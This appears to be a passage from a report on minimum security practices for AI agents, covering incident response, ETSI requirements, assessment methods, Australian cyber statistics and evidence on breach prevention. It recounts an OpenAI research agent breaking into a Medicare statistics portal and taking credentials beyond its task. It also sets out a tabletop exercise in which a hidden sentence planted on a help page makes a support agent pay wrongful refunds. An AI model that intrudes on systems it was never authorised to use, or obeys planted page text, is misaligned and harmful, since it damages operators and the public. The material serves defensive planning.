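A company that rents its model depends on the supplier even more. The supplier may have withdrawn the last version that worked safely, and some of the evidence may exist only in the supplier's logs. The contract should therefore specify an emergency contact, a response time, a duty to preserve records and a minimum period for keeping old versions available.

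### Written plans, disclosure and disposal

ETSI requires tested incident and recovery plans but doesn't specify how often to test them. It only recommends that operators make sure they can restore a known good state, so a retailer could arguably conform with a recovery plan that it had tested once and that took three weeks to work. ETSI also recommends helping end-users and affected entities contain an incident's effects, and agreeing in contracts how to do so. It requires developers to have contingency plans for cases where no security update is possible. For prompt injection, such a plan would be something like the switch to drafting.

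Organisations tend to skip testing their incident response plans. TechRepublic's *Is Australia's Public Sector Ready for a Major Cyber Security Incident?* cites a 2023 survey in which 82% of Australian government entities had a plan. Of the entities with a plan, 69% had put it into action at least every two years, or about 57% of all entities.

The vulnerability disclosure policy that ETSI requires should give a security address, a target reply time and rules for testers, who might, for example, be allowed to try to manipulate the agent from their own accounts but not to read other customers' data. Because a fault may not recur, the policy should ask for the full conversation and the time it took place. It should also give a phone number for attacks in progress, since an inbox can go unread for a day. Tony Burke, Australia's cyber security minister, estimated that AI has cut the time needed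 to exploit a flaw from about two and a half years to about 10 hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*).

Disposal also matters after an incident, because someone could redeploy a poisoned model by accident. ETSI requires developers and operators to involve the data custodian and securely delete the applicable data and configuration details when they decommission a model or system. It also requires secure disposal when an organisation transfers or shares ownership of a model or its training data. The retailer can keep one encrypted copy of a poisoned model offline as evidence, with a set deletion date, and delete the other copies from its servers, backups and programmers' machines.

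The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025 as a voluntary guide to sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with CISA and its partners. It grew out of two exercises with government agencies and companies. Its checklists cover what to report, such as how the incident was detected and which AI components it affected, and it explains how CISA handles and passes on the information. It is much less useful for deciding how to restore a poisoned model. The playbook relies on legal protections in a 2015 information-sharing law that Congress let lapse in late 2025 and then revived only temporarily, so companies should check the law's status before sharing anything sensitive.

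The playbook doesn't appear to have a direct successor. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to CISA's general response playbooks and for creating a new centre to share AI threat information. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted in 2026 still ranked developing incident response playbooks as the third most cost-effective priority in AI security, which suggests they didn't consider the existing ones sufficient.

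### The intrusion into the Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI's June intrusion into the Australian government's health statistics portal shows how long organisations can take to respond to an incident. In *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company's research team was using an internal model on 18 June to research public spending on medicines.

The model was experimental and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it was working on a question about medicines for skin conditions, one of the research questions OpenAI gives models to train them to use published statistics. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public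 health insurance programme, which Services Australia runs. There it found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament, to reconstruct what followed.

| Australian date | Event | Days since the intrusion |
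|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the intrusion by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address for security tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia finds the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and reports it to the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
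| 24 September | Albanese announces the incident | 97 |

Of the 83 days before the email, OpenAI was unaware of the intrusion for at most 54 and knew about it without telling the agency for at least 29. Calling the Australian Signals Directorate in August would have saved about a month, whereas the delay in reading the email added only about a day and a half. OpenAI also reported the intrusion as a "security vulnerability" through a channel for flaws, although its model had already exploited the flaw. Teams that receive such reports should first handle any that mention actual access.

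The email also seems to have been wrong about what the agent took. It said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the later account in IT-Online lists credentials among what the model retrieved. Anyone who receives such a notice should change every password and key on the affected server without waiting for the sender to finish investigating.

Early assessments of the other affected websites also changed. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, describing the agent's contact with three other agencies' sites as "entirely normal". A few days later, OpenAI said its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and had obtained configuration details and logs from a crime-mapping tool in New South Wales. OpenAI found all this only because, after July's Hugging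 Face intrusion, it reviewed earlier activity across "billions" of training and evaluation runs.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the intrusion and for how it had handled its response. The minister responsible for Services Australia asked for the portal's data to move to the government's newer open-data site because the portal was a legacy system. For a public statistics service, retiring the system may well be simpler than proving that a repaired one is clean.

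### The review of 10 November

The prime minister's department led a rapid review of the incident with the Australian Signals Directorate, the Australian AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and two other bodies. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings. Marles said the review found the country's cyber defences to be strong, but outsiders can't check this without the findings. In 2024 the national auditor found Services Australia's management of cyber incidents only "partially effective" and doubted that the agency could keep operating after a serious one.

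Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes three of the recommendations. Under Recommendation 3, the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would include reports of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. Albanese described this to reporters as mandatory reporting, but the recommendation is only to consider it. The planned law on frontier developers would create the duty to report.

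Recommendation 4 proposes protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, to encourage early reporting. They would be similar to Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how regulators can use information that a company volunteers. The planned law may or may not include these protections. Piper Alderman notes that a parliamentary committee had also asked for them, and that the government's announcement of the law didn't mention them.

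Recommendation 8, on possible criminal offences, could have the opposite effect by giving companies that fear prosecution a reason to say as little as possible. The AI researcher Toby Walsh defended criminal liability, arguing that AI companies are too wealthy for fines to hurt. The two recommendations are compatible if the law applies the offence to companies that failed to take reasonable precautions and protects what they report. Existing criminal and privacy laws may already apply to some AI intrusions, as Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* discusses. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over this incident.

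### Present reporting duties

Most existing duties depend on what kind of harm occurred or who suffered it, and few mention AI. These are some of the main duties.

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, in the EU and UK versions | Organisations that control personal data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours to the regulator; without undue delay to the people affected if the risk is high |
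| Australia's Privacy Act | Most organisations with a turnover above A$3 million | A data breach likely to cause serious harm | Up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach, then as soon as practicable |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Larger organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and online marketplaces | A significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, a month for a final report |
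| Australia's critical infrastructure law | Operators of critical infrastructure | A cyber incident that affects the asset | 12 hours if the impact is significant, otherwise 72 |
| US securities rules | Companies listed in the US | A material cyber incident | Four business days after deciding that it is material |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
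| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |

Some of these reporting rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting breaches from 72 hours to 96 and requiring reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches. The start date of the AI Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, including the reporting duty, is also uncertain.

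A retailer that lost money through its agent but leaked no personal data would probably not have to report the incident under any of these rules, unless it was listed in the US and the loss was material. If the agent gave one customer another's address, the GDPR's 72-hour reporting period could start. The retailer can send an incomplete report within that time and add details later. If it decides no report is necessary, it still has to record the breach.

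Companies could decide for themselves whether to notify anyone of breaches by their AI agents, such as the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this to Australia's parliament in October, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, and both said they would welcome a legal duty to notify.

### A two-hour exercise

The retailer can test its plan in an afternoon with a programmer, a support manager, someone who knows privacy law, and a leader who reveals the events one at a time. They use the development environment, which contains invented orders.

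In this invented scenario, an attacker steals a marketing contractor's login at 9:00 and adds a sentence to the help page on damaged packaging. The sentence, which is invisible to people reading the page, instructs the agent to approve a refund for anyone who mentions a dented box. By 15:00 the agent has paid 150 wrongful refunds averaging $40, or $6,000. With the usual $22,600 of other refunds, the total for the past 24 hours is $28,600, so the $30,000 cap hasn't blocked any refunds. The team gets its first clue at 15:00, and its response time is measured from then.

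| Minutes | What the leader reveals | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Finance has noticed a jump in refunds for damaged packaging | Put one person in charge and start a written record |
| 5 | Refunds are still going out | Withdraw the refund permission by minute 10; leave order lookups on |
| 20 | A programmer offers to restart the server "to be safe" | Refuse until they have copied the logs, memory and help pages |
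| 35 | Every suspicious refund followed version 13 of one page | End the contractor's sessions, reset the login, and check every page that account has edited |
| 55 | Version 12 is back, but a test customer still gets a refund | Find the planted sentence in the search index and the false policy in saved summaries; remove both |
| 80 | A customer asks whether anyone saw her address | Check replies and order lookups for leaks, then decide whether to notify and write down why |
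| 100 | The support manager wants refunds back on | Rerun the attack and some honest claims first; turn them on only if both tests pass |

The false recovery at minute 55 is most likely to fool people, because the page looks correct and someone will want to close the incident. The leader should also check whether the team can withdraw the refund permission without help from the one programmer who built the agent. At $1,000 an hour, a short delay costs little, but it would be expensive for an agent with larger limits.

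Staff then have to check all 165 refunds the agent paid after reading the altered page, which takes five and a half hours at two minutes each. Fifteen of the refunds were genuine. Most of the other 150 customers did nothing wrong, and the agent told them they qualified. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The retailer will probably let honest customers keep the money and pursue only accounts linked to the attacker. It also has to keep all 165 conversations out of the next training set until someone has checked them.

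The exercise should lead to specific changes. The retailer normally makes about 14 automatic refunds an hour, and the attack raised this to 39. An alert at 30 would have gone off by about 10:00, after roughly $1,000 in losses. Refunds vary over the day, so the threshold should too. The retailer could also require a second person to approve edits to any page the agent reads, and use ordinary code to block payment of a damage claim until the customer provides a photo. The retailer also adds several wordings of the planted sentence to the attacks that run overnight after each retraining.

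## Judging whether the minimum has been met

An auditor, buyer or board member has to judge from outside whether the retailer's support agent meets the minimum. They should use repeatable tests wherever possible and ask for a separate result for each practice. A single overall score is easier to report, but it can change because the requirements have changed, which is largely why Australia's score for the Essential Eight fell sharply in one year. An average is worse, because it can be high even when one control doesn't work at all.

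### Grades of evidence

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2025) sorts evidence into four grades in its guide for assessors and asks them to use the best they can reasonably get. The last two columns apply the grades to the retailer's $30,000 daily cap on refunds.

| Grade | What the assessor relies on | Example for the cap | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | A policy or a spoken statement | The refund policy mentions a cap | Nobody may have built it |
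| Fair | A copy of the settings, such as a report or screenshot | A screenshot from October shows $30,000 | Someone may have changed the setting since |
| Good | The settings in the system itself | The assessor opens the refund service and sees $30,000 | The code may ignore the setting |
| Excellent | A simulated activity that tests the control | In a test copy with a $100 cap, the assessor requests two $60 refunds and the service refuses the second | The live system may have different settings |

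Even excellent evidence from a test on a copy of the system may not reflect the live settings, so the assessor should also check the live setting for any important limit. Because this takes time, it makes sense to prioritize the controls whose failure would do the most harm, such as limits on refunds and on access to other customers' orders, and to accept screenshots for some of the rest.

Suppliers often offer a report of their own tests. A buyer should ask for the test cases and choose a few for the assessor to rerun, because the report alone doesn't show that the results are reliable.

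The grades suit ordinary code better than models. If the system refuses one refund above the cap, that is strong evidence that the cap works. But one failed prompt injection is very weak evidence that a model is secure, because an attack that succeeds 1% of the time can still fail 300 times in a row. For anything that depends on the model's behaviour, the assessor needs to know how many attacks the testers tried, how many succeeded, and whether the testers could adapt them.

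### Wording that two assessors read differently

Even with good evidence, assessors can reach different verdicts if they disagree about what a requirement means. ETSI expects developers who offer a programming interface to apply "appropriate" controls against attacks through it, and assessors could defend different readings of that word. One might accept a limit of 1,000 requests a minute because it keeps the service running, while another might want 60 an hour because a competitor could use the interface to copy the model.

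The requirement to give a system only the permissions it needs has the same problem. Suppose the retailer's agent uses a database account that can read every order but can't change any. The first assessor passes it because the agent has to read orders and can't change them, while the second fails it because the agent only needs the orders of the customer it is talking to.

For its own system, the retailer could rewrite the requirement like this:

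> The order service returns an order to the agent only if it belongs to the customer logged in to that conversation. Using the agent's credentials, the assessor requests 20 orders that belong to other customers. The service must refuse all 20 and log each refusal. The retailer repeats the test after any change to the order service or the agent's tools.

The read-only account now clearly fails. The assessors could still argue about whether 20 requests are enough, but that is a much smaller disagreement.

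A European standard couldn't contain a rule about orders or customers, because it also has to cover systems that have neither. A single standard for hospitals, banks and shops has to be worded broadly, so the organisation has to write the testable version itself. It should agree that version with the assessor before the assessment starts, when neither side knows the result. The assessor should also ask what the testable version leaves out, such as addresses that the model memorised in training.

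### Conformance assessment and certificates

ETSI plans to address some of these problems with TS 104 216, a specification for assessing conformity with EN 304 223. It was still in development when techUK, a British technology trade association, published *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. A buyer should check whether ETSI has since published the specification, and ask any supplier that advertises conformity who assessed it and how. If the supplier assessed itself, the buyer can request a table that lists all 49 requirements, the evidence for each, and the reason for treating any as inapplicable.

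Another specification, TS 104 008 (ETSI, 2026), argues that one-time audits are no longer sufficient for AI systems that developers update and retrain, and sets out a method for automated, ongoing assessment. The retailer retrains its model every month, so an annual audit would examine only one of about 12 versions. Automation works well for checks such as comparing file hashes or confirming that the refund cap is on, but it is less suited to judging whether the retailer has considered the right attacks.

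Several schemes cover AI to some extent. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore extended its two marks for organisations to AI in 2025, and the Cloud Security Alliance runs the STAR for AI programme.

| Scheme | What stands behind it | What a buyer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's Cyber Essentials mark | An assessment of basic measures, mainly for smaller organisations | Did the assessment include the AI system? |
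| Singapore's Cyber Trust mark | A risk-based assessment with five tiers, for organisations with more extensive digital operations | Which tier, and did it include the AI system? |
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | The supplier's own answers to a questionnaire | What evidence supports the answers? |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | Those answers plus an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an outside auditor | Which products and sites does the certificate cover? |

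A buyer can use any of these to screen out suppliers that have done nothing. But they mostly concern how an organisation manages security, and none of them tells a buyer whether a particular agent will pay a fraudulent refund. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance among the field's priorities, so they presumably considered the existing ones inadequate. (Irregular, where three of the authors work, also sells audits.)

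### The Essential Eight's record

Australia has scored its government bodies against the Essential Eight for several years and published the overall results. ASD (2023) reported that 25% of federal entities had reached Maturity Level Two overall, an improvement. *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2024* (2024) put the figure at 15%. The figure rose to 22% in 2025, or about 40 of the 180 entities that responded. Level Two has been compulsory for just over half of all federal entities since July 2022.

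*The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) breaks the results down by measure.

| Share of entities at Level Two or higher | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict Microsoft Office macros | 64% | 68% | 81% |
| Regular backups | 70% | 59% | 67% |
| Patch operating systems | 46% | 51% | 62% |
| Patch applications | 44% | 45% | 56% |
| User application hardening | 48% | 37% | 49% |
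| Application control | 57% | 36% | 48% |
| Restrict administrative privileges | 40% | 31% | 46% |
| Multi-factor authentication | 54% | 23% | 34% |
| **All eight** | **25%** | **15%** | **22%** |

Much of the fall in 2024 came from a change in the requirements. In November 2023 ASD began requiring multi-factor authentication that resists phishing. Earlier versions of the requirements hadn't specified which factors counted, so some entities had relied on security questions or "trusted signals". An entity that changed nothing could lose its Level Two rating over the following months. ASD also moved Microsoft's recommended list of blocked programs from Level Three to Level Two, and changed how entities should decide which data to back up.

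The 25% figure for 2023 probably overstated how secure government networks were, so the fall to 15% in 2024 doesn't mean they became less secure. The rise from 15% to 22% in 2024–25 is a fairer comparison because the maturity model didn't change in that period.

The overall figure is also low because an entity's overall level is that of its weakest measure. The average of the eight shares in 2025 is 55%, but the overall share could not exceed the 34% for multi-factor authentication. Under this rule, good backups cannot make up for bad passwords. Partial progress does not count either, so an entity that raised seven measures from Level Zero to Level Two would stay at Level Zero overall until it raised the eighth.

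The evidence behind these numbers is fairly weak. They come from entities' answers to a survey, and ASD sent its own specialists to assess only seven entities that year. ASD also scans government websites and mail servers from outside, which provides better evidence, but scan results can be misleading too. For example, the share of servers with effective website encryption fell slightly in 2025, mostly because ASD had become better at finding badly configured ones.

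ASD (2026) reported the 22% alongside much higher figures from a separate assessment of compliance with the government's protective security policy, in which 92% of entities were "Effective" overall and 79% were effective on technology security. The two measures use different methods, and the policy covers more than cybersecurity, so both sets of figures can be accurate.

Anyone who runs a checklist for AI will face the same problem sooner, because the attacks change faster, so every result should name the version of the checklist it refers to. When the requirements change, scoring everyone against both versions for a year would help readers tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the new rules.

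### Ratings by area

ASD Essentials has no overall rating. According to iTnews, organisations report area by area, such as identity services or internet-facing systems, and support each effectiveness rating with evidence such as independent tests and simulated exercises. The framework still has phases, but reaching one "describes implementation scope, not how secure the organisation is". This separates how much an organisation has installed from how well it works, which a maturity level had combined.

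Australia has a precedent for this. The Queensland Government's *Essential Eight guideline* rates the effectiveness of controls because the state found that the maturity model lacked flexibility. Ratings by area can also show a board where to spend money. An overall level doesn't distinguish a company with one weak measure from a company with eight, since they can both be at Level One.

But the single rating had advantages. "Maturity Level Two" fits into a contract or a tender form, and a director with no technical background can remember it. With a separate rating for each of the eight domains in the enterprise IT chapter, a buyer comparing three suppliers would have to weigh 24 ratings and decide whether weak identity services matter more than weak laptops. Assessors also have more room to disagree when they judge effectiveness than when they check for a listed setting, and suppliers will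 advertise their best areas.

A buyer can recover most of the simplicity by setting minimum ratings. For example, a contract could set one minimum for every area and a higher one for identity services. The supplier then passes or fails, and any failure is tied to a specific area. Old results don't carry over automatically, and ASD advises organisations to check their existing controls against the new framework instead of assuming they are equivalent. It has published an assessment process guide and a separate publication on AI to go with the chapters.

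### A scale from 0 to 3

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes a more mechanical method. It defines 62 controls and links each to a particular piece of evidence, such as a configuration file, a build log or a signature. An assessor inspects that evidence and scores the control from 0 to 3 according to a written rubric, giving no credit for statements about how seriously a company takes security.

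Software then combines the scores. Some controls are mandatory for a given defence, and others are alternatives that can compensate for one another. The strength of the defence is the lower of the weakest mandatory score and the strongest compensating score. Suppose a defence against model copying has two mandatory controls, a login (3) and a rate limit (1), and two compensating ones, an alert for mass queries (2) and a manual review (0). Its strength is 1, the lower of 1 and 2, so the excellent login doesn't make up for the poor rate limit.

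Finally, the software rates how feasible each attack technique in the MITRE ATLAS database would be, again from 0 to 3, where 3 is the easiest for the attacker. If any core defence against a technique scores 0, the technique gets a 3.

Huang and colleagues used a solver to prove that improving a control can never make an attack look easier. They also tried the method on five open-source AI projects, first as they were and then with a selected group of controls set to 3. For KServe, a system for running models, a summary index of risk fell from 198 to 184, and the number of techniques in the lowest feasibility band rose from two to nine. The projects' worst-case risk didn't change meaningfully because some techniques depended on controls outside the selected group, so someone who read only the index would have overestimated the progress.

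Two assessors who give the same scores will always get the same result, which is a clear improvement on a narrative report. But they could score a control differently, and people still have to choose the rubric and decide which defences are core. The solver can't check whether those choices are sensible. The results aren't probabilities of an attack, and the researchers don't offer them as a certificate.

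### Scoring the support agent

The eight practices are few enough to score by hand. On this simplified scale, a practice scores 0 if a necessary control is missing or failed a test, 1 if it covers only part of the system, 2 if records show that it covers the whole system, and 3 if the assessor has also confirmed that coverage directly. All the findings are invented.

| Practice | What the assessor found in December | Score |
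|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Five components chosen from the live system were all on the list, with the right versions | 3 |
| Provenance checks | Recalculated hashes matched for all 14 model files | 3 |
| Least privilege | The order service refused all 20 requests for other customers' orders, but the live refund service had no daily cap | 0 |
| Protection of models and data | Reports showed encryption and restricted access | 2 |
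| Human approval | A $150 test refund waited for a person | 3 |
| Adversarial testing | A repeated sample of attacks gave the same results as the retailer's report | 3 |
| Logging and monitoring | Ten refunds could all be traced to the original emails, and a test alert reached the right person | 3 |
| Incident response | A report described a successful exercise in September | 2 |

The scores add up to 19, an average of 2.4 out of 3, which a dashboard would probably show as green. A competitor that scored 2 on every practice would average 2.0 and look worse, although it would have no failed control.

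The retailer had switched the cap off for a sale on 27 November and forgotten to switch it back on. Without it, the agent could pay out up to $2 million a day instead of $30,000, even if staff rejected every refund above $100. Only checking the live setting revealed the problem, because the policy still mentioned the cap, the October screenshot still showed it, and the code worked in the test copy.

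Leaving the practice blank while the retailer fixes it would also be a mistake. The other seven average 2.7, so the agent's score would go up because a control had failed. Australia had a similar problem when its scale started at Level One. The agency told iTnews that it brought back Level Zero partly because "data points are often lost" without it.

The board should see all eight scores, lowest first, with the date and the model version. It should treat any 0 as a failure to meet the minimum. The retailer can restore the cap in a minute, but before raising the score, the assessor should check the live setting again and ask for a change that prevents a repeat, such as making every temporary increase expire automatically when the sale ends.

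## Evidence that minimum practices prevent breaches, and the attackers they do not stop

An assessor can tell the retailer whether its controls are in place, but not how many breaches they will prevent. Several studies suggest that minimum practices stop many common attacks on ordinary IT, although none measures the effect reliably. There is almost no evidence either way for AI systems. Minimum lists also aren't meant to stop the best-funded attackers, and AI is making ordinary attacks faster and cheaper.

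### Judging past attacks in hindsight

The agency behind the Top Four judged from its own 2011 cases that these practices would have mitigated at least 85% of intrusions. In 2014, the Cyber Security Operations Centre gave the same percentage but did not state how many cases it covered or what year they were from. Reviewing successful attacks shows how the attackers got in, but not what they would have tried if the practices had blocked them. For example, an attacker who wanted one agency's files but could not run unapproved programs might have used a stolen password instead.

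The UK's Cyber Essentials began in a similar way. Anne W writes in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that a forerunner of the NCSC investigated attacks on several large organisations and concluded that one or more of five controls would have stopped the attacks from progressing.

*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, reports a later, more systematic study of the five controls from Lancaster University, sponsored by the UK government. The researchers drew 200 software vulnerabilities at random from 10,488 in a public database and checked which ones affected four small firms, including a web developer and a hotel business. They reviewed each firm's network, settings and practices without carrying out any attacks, and two researchers independently judged whether the controls would help.

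Of the 137 vulnerabilities that affected at least one firm, the controls would have fully mitigated 95 (69.3%), partly mitigated 40 (29.2%) and left two unmitigated. For 38 of the 40, the firm depended on the vendor to release a fix, and an attacker can still breach a firm that is waiting for a patch. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the UK's technology department (DSIT) commissioned, cites an earlier report on this research for the claim that the controls mitigate 99% of vulnerabilities from the internet. The 99% appears to include partial mitigation, since 95 and 40 make 98.5% of 137.

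The study also assumed almost perfect implementation and left out phishing, insiders and targeted attacks. Its figure is a share of vulnerabilities, which can't be read as a share of breaches because attackers use some vulnerabilities far more than others.

In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) examined 45 real incidents that a security services company had handled. They drew a tree of the attacker's steps for each incident and marked where a control could have blocked the attack. The five Cyber Essentials controls alone would have stopped 25 of the 45 attacks in their earliest steps. Another 19 required both Cyber Essentials and additional controls, and one required only an additional control. When the researchers considered the whole first phase of each attack, the number stopped by the five controls alone fell to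 17. The most widely applicable additional controls were logging and monitoring (26 incidents) and staff education (23).

Patching contributed more than any other control in the Lancaster study, but it was relevant to only 19 of these 45 incidents. This is probably because the study started from a list of software flaws, which favours patching, whereas many of the real incidents began with a phishing email.

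### Insurance claims and careful firms

The most impressive figures come from insurers. DSIT's evaluation cites 2022 data in which organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims than uncertified holders of the same policy. Anne W gives a later figure of 92%, from the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. In 2024 a UK minister said the government could now prove that the scheme improved security.

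The data don't prove that certification prevents breaches, because careful firms are more likely to certify and also less likely to suffer a breach. Suppose certification has no effect, and each year careful firms make 1 claim per 100 firms while careless firms make 5. If 10% of certified firms and 80% of uncertified firms are careless, 1,000 certified firms would make 14 claims a year and 1,000 uncertified firms would make 42. The certified firms would still make 67% fewer claims.

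Explaining the whole 92% this way would take a more extreme difference. If certified firms make 92% fewer claims, uncertified firms claim 12.5 times as often. Careless firms would therefore have to be at least 12.5 times as likely to claim as careful ones, and carelessness at least 12.5 times as common among uncertified firms. That seems unlikely, particularly since many firms certify for reasons other than being careful. In DSIT's survey, 35% of users said their main reason for first certifying was that government contracts required it.

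However, the comparison may be unfair. According to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*, the free policy is for organisations with a turnover under £20 million and pays at most £25,000. A five-person charity may forget that its certificate came with insurance and so fail to claim, unlike a firm that paid for its policy. Anne W doesn't explain how the insurer chose the comparison group.

One case involves less self-selection. The NCSC reports that a wealth management company asked its 2,800 partner firms to get certified and then saw about 80% fewer incidents. There was apparently no comparison group, and a company may well do this after a bad year, when incidents would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

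DSIT's evaluators surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never certified. They relied mostly on opinions and didn't try to measure the effect on successful attacks, because attacks can be infrequent and victims may not disclose them. Of the certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them. But the organisations that had never certified were similarly confident in their own security, which the evaluators think was probably overconfidence.

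In North America, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' claims with their answers to security questionnaires. The strongest of the 12 controls in its report, *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, was automated hardening, in which software applies secure settings to every machine. Organisations that used it were six times less likely to have an incident, Computer Weekly reported. But a company that can do this probably has a good IT department, which would reduce incidents in other ways too. In a later study by the broker, phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication reduced the likelihood of a breach by only 9% compared with the standard kind, according to TechIntelPro. Both groups had some form of multi-factor authentication, so they may have been more alike in other respects.

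All of these studies suggest that the ordinary measures help prevent breaches, which is reason enough for a retailer to adopt them, though it shouldn't expect them to reduce its own risk by 92%.

### IBM's 97%

The best-known figure on AI controls comes from IBM, which sells security products. IBM (2025) reported that 97% of organisations with a breach of an AI model or application lacked AI access controls. About 78 of the 600 organisations studied (13%) had such a breach, so the 97% represents about 76 organisations. The latest figure, from IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), is 92% of the roughly 126 organisations, out of 602, that had an AI-related breach.

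Neither percentage shows that access controls prevent breaches, because we would also need to know how many organisations without a breach lacked them. Suppose 10,000 companies use AI and 100 of them have an AI breach, of which 92 lacked access controls. If 92% of the other 9,900 also lacked them, companies without access controls were breached at the same rate as those with them, but if only half did, they were breached about 11 times as often.

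| Share of the other 9,900 companies that lacked controls | Breach rate without controls | Breach rate with controls | Apparent effect of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8% | 0.16% | Risk is 11 times lower |
| 92% | 1.0% | 1.0% | None |
| 98% | 0.9% | 3.9% | Risk is 4 times higher |

IBM can't say which row is closest to the truth, because every organisation in its study had suffered a breach of some kind.

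Its data do allow a rough comparison between organisations with an AI breach and those with only other breaches. Of all 602 organisations, 40% (about 241) used access controls on AI models and data. If the 40% and the 92% are based on the same measure of access controls, about 10 of those 241 had an AI breach (4%), compared with 116 of the 361 without controls (32%).

The two questions behind the eightfold difference may not match, though a difference that large is hard to dismiss. The 92% refers to "proper" controls, and someone whose model has been breached is unlikely to describe its controls as proper. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) adds that the organisations reported on themselves, and that the researchers chose them by judgement rather than at random. It also notes that IBM sells the identity and encryption products that its findings favour.

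The causes of the breaches are better evidence for a minimum checklist. IBM (2026) found that the most common causes were compromised programming interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and misconfigured cloud services (27%). Tight permissions and an inventory of connected tools address these weaknesses. Prompt injection was less common but among the most expensive causes, averaging $5.89 million per breach.

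### Five security levels for model weights

Minimum practices have to be affordable for everyone, so they can't include defences against the most capable attackers. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research institute RAND set out five security levels, each corresponding to a stronger attacker who might try to steal a model. The examples below are invented.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Example |
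|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A student tries passwords from an old leak |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once | A criminal scans the internet for unpatched model servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A gang bribes an administrator to copy the weights |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | An intelligence service spends months inside a supplier |
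| SL5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations | A state makes stealing one model a national goal |

The retailer's eight practices probably put it at about SL2. An administrator could still copy the weights to a portable drive, which the daily limit on outgoing network traffic wouldn't prevent. The retailer can accept this risk because the base model is public and no state is likely to want a version tuned on parcel complaints.

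A company training one of the world's most capable models needs protection against attackers that minimum practices don't stop. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what the top security level, SL5, would require. The preliminary draft, dated March and released in May, assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, so it contains only what SL5 adds to or changes in that catalogue of controls. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, so that companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

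Under the draft, the network that trains and runs the model has no connection to outside networks. The weights stay in isolated enclaves with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. The retailer also limits outgoing data, but the SL5 limit has to hold even if other security measures fail. Staff with the most sensitive access are extensively vetted and enter protected areas in pairs. Shielding keeps electromagnetic signals from leaking out of the building. Most of these measures would make no sense for the retailer, whose agent couldn't answer customers' emails from a network with no outside connection.

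Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even these measures would be enough. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help, and nobody can yet reliably detect data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the field's most important priority, but no company can put such a strategy on its own checklist.

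### What AI gives ordinary attackers

Sorting attackers by skill and budget is harder when software can supply the skill. While researching medicines for skin conditions, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal by a route it found itself. The agent used an internal model, so breaches by criminals are a better guide to what ordinary attackers can do.

In IBM's 2026 study, one in four organisations that suffered a malicious attack said it was AI-driven, a 56% increase over the previous year. Another 11% couldn't tell whether AI was involved. According to Emerging Europe, AI-driven attacks cost an average of $6.04 million, about $1 million more than malicious attacks without AI. AI may not have caused the extra cost, because 62% of the AI-driven attacks targeted critical infrastructure, where breaches can be expensive anyway.

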